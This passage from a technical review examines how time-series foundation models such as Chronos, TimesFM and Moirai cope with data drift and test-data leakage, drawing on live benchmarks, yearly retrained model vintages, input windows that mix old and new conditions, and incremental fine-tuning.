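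Dai and colleagues' formal argument concerns transformations that leave the rules of a domain intact. Rescaling share returns does no harm, but rescaling an electrocardiogram can, because the height of a wave can be a sign of disease. A universal model can rely only on transformations that are harmless in every domain, and Dai and colleagues argue that the only such transformation is the one that changes nothing. Without a shared rule to narrow the search, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε on windows of d values can grow as 1/ε^d in the worst case. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is ten billion examples.

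Some researchers attribute these models' trouble with drift to training on incompatible domains. A network trained this way has to compromise between the domains, so it may end up as a compute-heavy smoothing filter that continues the recent average after conditions have changed. If it reads only past values, it also cannot foresee an outside intervention, such as a new electricity tariff, so its minimum error grows with the size of the intervention.

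The formal argument is weaker than it seems because its worst case covers every possible sequence of numbers, whereas most recorded series are fairly smooth, vary with the time of day or return to a usual level. A network can use these regularities even if no rule holds exactly everywhere. Pretraining neither causes nor removes the minimum error, which applies equally to a small model that reads only the building's own past demand. That minimum is a reason to add inputs.

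The point about hedging is better. Dai and colleagues give the window 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a steady trend or a controlled system approaching a target of 10. The example does not quite work, because a system that follows their equation slows down from the start and would go 1, 2, 2.9, 3.7, 4.4. But the two are hard to tell apart when readings are noisy, and a network that receives only numbers has no other information to distinguish them.

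Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models help when a series has little history, and they favour large models for groups of related domains, such as electricity load and traffic. They attribute the high scores of universal models on public benchmarks largely to memorisation and to test data that leaked into training.

### Why older benchmarks cannot settle it

The suspicion of leakage is reasonable. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets the developers of 22 published models had used, and for what. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. Developers had used one dataset of Australian electricity demand to pretrain Lag-Llama, to fine-tune and test Moirai, and to test Chronos and TimesFM on supposedly unseen data. Lag-Llama's pretraining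 data also included ETTh1, the electrical transformer dataset used to compare many of the methods in earlier sections. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

Meyer and colleagues call this direct leakage and distinguish it from indirect leakage, in which the test series is new to the model but the training data included a related series from the same dates. Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) demonstrated indirect leakage with public transport in Madrid. They trained a model on bus, road and train ridership and tested it on the metro. The mean absolute error was 439 when all training series stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it, although the model never received any metro data.

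That was close to the worst possible case, because nearly all the training series moved together with the metro. Meyer and colleagues tested a more diluted case, training a small transformer on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices. The model then forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, through the COVID-19 crash of 2020. Up to 1 May, its average error was about 217 when the training data for the seven indices ended in December 2019 and about 190 when they ran to the end of 2020. The model with the longer indices did better in eight of ten training runs. Later in the year the two versions were equally accurate, so the gain came from training data that covered the crash, not from having more data. The test covered only one crash and one small network, so it doesn't establish how much a large released model would gain.

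General-purpose language models can also forecast, and their training data contains a good deal about the recent past. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared errors on 120 weekly series of Google searches before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two such models. After the cutoff, error was 15% higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12% higher for DeepSeek-V3. The errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0, whose training data covered neither period, differed by less than 2% between the periods. The later period was therefore barely harder to forecast, and most of the language models' increase in error probably came from lacking information about it.

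### What it is worth to have trained on a series

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, November 2026) puts an upper limit on how much direct leakage raises the scores of released forecasters. The training collection of Chronos includes daily rainfall from one group of US weather stations, but not from other stations of the same national network. Yang and colleagues compared 299 windows from the included stations with 300 from the others, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast. They checked day by day that the 299 windows were in the released training files.

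Four versions of Chronos, from 20 million to 709 million parameters, all had a slightly higher loss on windows from their own training data than on other windows. This was partly because rain at the training stations was harder to predict, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for a measure of difficulty that uses no model. After the adjustment, the best estimate was still that training on a station's record gave no advantage, though the data were compatible with an advantage of up to 5.2% of the loss, or 5.7% if nearby gauges are counted as one.

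To explain why the effect is so small, they then planted copies of series in a training set and continued training six models on it. Five of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a planted series before they forecast it measurably better, and the sixth, Moirai, showed no measurable improvement even after 320. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the rainfall records in about one random extract, and almost never included a whole window.

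The limit applies to one variable and one family of models. It also leaves out indirect leakage, because the two groups of gauges recorded many of the same storms. The result weakens the claim that models got their benchmark scores by memorising the test series, but the gains in the Madrid and stock-market experiments came from indirect leakage.

Yang and colleagues also looked at 1,055 windows that began in June 2024 or later, after the models were released. A simple statistic of the raw readings distinguished these windows from those of 2010–2014 with an AUROC of 0.61, just above the limit of 0.60 they had set in advance for a fair comparison. The 46-million-parameter Chronos had about 8% lower loss on the newer windows than on older windows from the same pool of stations, although the newer ones were certainly not in its training data. So rainfall records a decade apart differ by more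 than the leakage one would want to measure. The experiment does not show why they differ, and weather can vary from year to year without any lasting change in climate. As with the frozen models discussed earlier, comparing several models on the same new data avoids this problem.

### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, made such a comparison in September. Every forecast started on 1 January 2026, a date they say is after the release of all the models. They tested four classical methods, three models trained separately on each dataset, and six pretrained models. They measured error with MASE, the mean absolute error divided by the error of a simple seasonal forecast on the earlier part of the series. The table gives the lowest error in each group of methods.

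| Data | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

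Pretrained models had the best average rank across series in the first five rows. On Danish electricity data, the best method was Theta, a classical technique that combines a trend line with exponential smoothing. With only 46 series, its lead over the best pretrained models could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that pretraining helps or that it does harm. On exchange rates, the test found no significant differences among the 13 methods, which included a forecast that repeats the values from one season earlier.

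Leakage of the test values cannot explain the five wins. Nor can the idea that a universal model only smooths the data, since it also beat classical smoothing. But the networks that Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained on a single dataset came close on air quality and fairly close on weather. This fits the advice of Dai and colleagues to use specialised models where there is enough history. The comparison also slightly favours pretraining, because the best of six models tends to look better than the best of three.

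The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model cut the error of the best classical method by 17% to 28%. These series had almost no measurable seasonality, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not attribute the gains to regular patterns. They suggest instead that the models were familiar with this kind of data from pretraining. TimesFM's developers describe its training data as mostly Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion values up to late 2023.

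To test this, they ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series. On Wikipedia, the TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than the Chronos models on average. On everything else, the difference was 0.09. Some series are harder to forecast than others, but that cannot explain the gap, because all the models forecast the same ones. The effect is small, and TimesFM could be better at page views for some other reason. If familiarity does explain it, testing on later dates ensures that a model hasn't trained on the answers, but still favors models that trained on the same kind of series.

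The pretrained models were also overconfident. On the electricity data, their 80% intervals contained the true value only 62% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% for Theta. If the manager uses a forecast to decide how much spare capacity to keep, such narrow intervals could cost more than a small gain in average accuracy would save.

All the forecasts started from the same date and reached between two days and eight months ahead, so they provide little evidence about what happens after a sudden break.

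### Benchmarks that keep running

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the true values exist and scores them as the values arrive, so its test data cannot become outdated. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark that uses data from the software site GitHub. Models forecast the numbers of new issues, pull requests, code uploads and stars for 400 popular projects. These numbers change suddenly when a project publishes a release or attracts attention.

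In the results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models took the first four places among eleven methods. On a scale where 1 is the error of always forecasting zero, the median error was 0.61 for TimesFM and between 0.76 and 0.79 for the other three. The best of the remaining methods, which repeats the last season, had 1.27. Many projects have hours or days with hardly any events, so a method can do worse than always forecasting zero. On the measure that covers the whole range of predicted outcomes, even TimesFM was slightly worse than a constant zero, at 1.06. The hourly forecasts had started only on 8 February, so these results cannot show whether the lead lasts.

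Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, reported less stable results in August. Their benchmark draws on public data streams, including weather, river levels, bike sharing and cryptocurrency prices. Ten of its 17 datasets were complete enough to score, and the scoring covered about a month. The table gives average ranks among 12 methods, where lower is better. RMSE measures the error of a single best forecast, and CRPS measures the error of the whole predicted distribution.

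| Model | Rank by RMSE | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto 1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA (classical) | 7.45 | 8.70 |

On three well-known static benchmarks, Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live test, these three ranked worst by CRPS among the eight pretrained models. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 also did badly on stability, which Wen and colleagues define as the standard deviation of a model's error from day to day. They conclude that the leaders of static benchmarks degrade under drift, and that robustness to drift largely explains the change in rankings.

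The evidence does not support that conclusion. A standard deviation shows how much the error fluctuates, not whether it grows with time since the training period, so a model that is equally bad every day would get a perfect stability score. Toto contradicts the explanation, since it ranked second by CRPS but among the worst for stability. The best models by RMSE were also among the worst by CRPS, which is odd because Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the two kinds of score largely agreed. A problem in how the benchmark converts the output of some models could cause this pattern.

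Wen and colleagues' weekly results also conflict with their main table. Over four consecutive weeks, the lead by CRPS passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, although the first three rank near the bottom overall. Most pretrained models still beat all four classical methods on new data. The exceptions were Toto, which had the worst RMSE rank of all the methods, and TimesFM-2.5, which had a worse CRPS rank than ARIMA.

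### Models trained one year at a time

None of these tests isolates the effect of the training cutoff, because released models also differ in size, design and data. Rahimikia and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences for financial data by training small versions of Chronos and TimesFM from scratch for each year, on daily share returns up to the end of that year. Chen and colleagues used these annual vintages to forecast monthly returns above the risk-free interest rate for the US stock market and 13 others, from 2001 on. They changed only the vintage and always used the same history of returns up to the forecast date as input.

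For example, when forecasting the US market for January 2010, the newest vintage available at the time would have been the one that ends in 2009. Chen and colleagues compared it with the vintage a year older and with the one that ends in 2010, whose training data include that month. They express errors in points, where 100 is the squared error of a forecast that always predicts the average of past returns.

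| Change of vintage | US market | 13 other markets |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of data, all from before the forecast date | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| One more year of data, from after the forecast date | +5.65 | +5.71 |

Training on data from after the forecast date improved forecasts in the stock-index experiment of Meyer and colleagues, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues the extra year made them worse. Averaged over the three vintages whose training data extend past the forecast date, US errors were higher in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Chen and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from later markets may be less useful in earlier ones. If so, each vintage suits its own period, and later data can harm forecasts just as outdated data can.

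This explanation fits the results only partly. Each vintage also trains on all earlier years, so one more year changes a small share of its data. If markets drift gradually, it is hard to see why adding the year after the forecast date should worsen forecasts eight times as much as adding the year before improves them. The effect also depended on the other training data. When the vintages trained on shares from around the world, the later ones were slightly better for the US market, by a median of 1.37 points. Adding data on the factors that drive returns made them worse again, by 3.64 points.

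Chen and colleagues point out that their design measures the effect of replacing one trained model with another, not the effect of the added data alone. Each vintage was trained from scratch, so the order of the data and other random factors in training also differ. Random variation in a single vintage should largely cancel out, because the vintage that ends in 2010 has one year of data too many for 2010 but is the newest permitted one for 2011. The experiment still cannot show what in the added year made the difference.

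Chen and colleagues tested ageing by freezing the model vintage trained on data through 2000 and using it for all later years. Its median error was 15.1 points higher than that of vintages renewed every year. The vintage trained through 2009 lost a median of only 1.5 points after its cutoff. The 2000 vintage had fewer years to learn from, so its larger loss may be due as much to the small size of its archive as to its age.

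### Old conditions inside the input window

A pretrained forecaster can also receive outdated data when it makes a prediction. If the manager gives it three weeks of demand and the walls were insulated a week ago, the first two weeks describe the building before that change. Bulut (2026), in *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts*, measured in October how much such a mixture worsens forecasts.

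The test used simulated share returns, so the right forecast was known. In the stronger of two settings, the expected next return was either 0.4 times the last one, so that moves tended to continue, or −0.4 times the last one, so that they tended to reverse. Bulut created pairs of 256-return histories with identical latest 17, 65 or 129 returns and the same distribution for the next return. One history followed the current relation throughout, while the older part of the other followed the opposite relation. Any difference between the forecasts therefore came from the older returns.

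The test covered five pretrained models, three kinds of simulated returns and both directions of change, for 30 comparisons, each using 1,024 simulated histories. In all 30, the conflicting history reduced the share of cases in which the model did better than always predicting zero. For returns that imitate the volatility of the US stock market, that share was between 80% and 96% with a consistent history. When the relation had changed 128 returns earlier from reversing to continuing, the share was 64% for Chronos-2 and 65% for Moirai 2. After the opposite change, it was 44% and 42%.

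The recent returns contained enough information to beat the zero forecast. A simple linear rule fitted to the latest 65 returns did so in 99.5% of cases once all 65 came from the new relation. But 16 returns after the change, when most of its data were still old, the rule did worse than predicting zero. The pretrained models beat the same rule fitted to all 256 returns in 72% to 94% of cases, so they gave some extra weight to recent data, but not enough.

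Dai and colleagues propose measuring this kind of adaptation by time to recovery, the number of steps after a break until the error returns to its earlier average. Their formula counts the first step with a low enough error as recovery, so a single lucky forecast can satisfy it. Averaging over many simulated histories, as Bulut did, avoids this problem, but it is hard to do with real data, where a series rarely breaks in the same way twice.

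Bulut tested whether a shorter input window would help, using real returns from 56 assets between January 2025 and September 2026. Cutting the input from 256 to 64 returns increased the error of all five models by 1% to 3%, and none of them was better than predicting zero at either length. The older returns apparently helped more by reducing noise than they hurt by misleading the models, as in the earlier calculations of the best window. The comparison covers only two lengths and one selection of assets, so an intermediate window might have done better.

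### Fine-tuning a pretrained model as data arrive

Users can also keep training a pretrained model on their own data. In *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this with Chronos and Time-MoE, a model whose expert subnetworks each handle part of the input. They used hourly flight data from 2019 to 2021 and half-hourly bike-sharing data from Chengdu in 2023, and cut each into ten consecutive parts. On every part they compared three procedures:

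- leaving the pretrained model unchanged
- continuing to train the model from the previous part on the new part alone
- starting again from the pretrained model and training on all the data so far

Continued training cut the squared error on most parts of the flight data to less than 0.7 times that of the unchanged model. This advantage shrank abruptly on the fifth part, which begins in March 2020, when COVID-19 sharply reduced air travel. The advantage of training on all the data so far did not shrink in this way. On the flight data, this method reduced the error of Time-MoE to between 0.2 and 0.4 times that of the unchanged model, and the error of Chronos to between 0.3 and 0.6 times.

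Small forecasters trained only on these datasets lost more accuracy from piecemeal updates. On the fifth part of the flight data, one of them had about ten times the error it had after training on all the data so far. This supports the idea that broad pretraining makes a model easier to update. But with continued training on the flight data, the small models were more accurate than Chronos, and some small models also beat larger ones when trained on all the data.

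The pretrained models' improvement, which Liu and colleagues describe as sustained, lasted only in the sense that updated models stayed better than unchanged ones. The gap did not widen as more parts of the data arrived, so the models gained from each update without getting steadily better at the task. Pooling all the data also worked best for the simulated houses of Raisch and colleagues, as long as the houses did not change. On the flight data, pooling worked even across the pandemic, probably because a large model that starts from pretrained weights and trains on both periods can learn to treat them differently.
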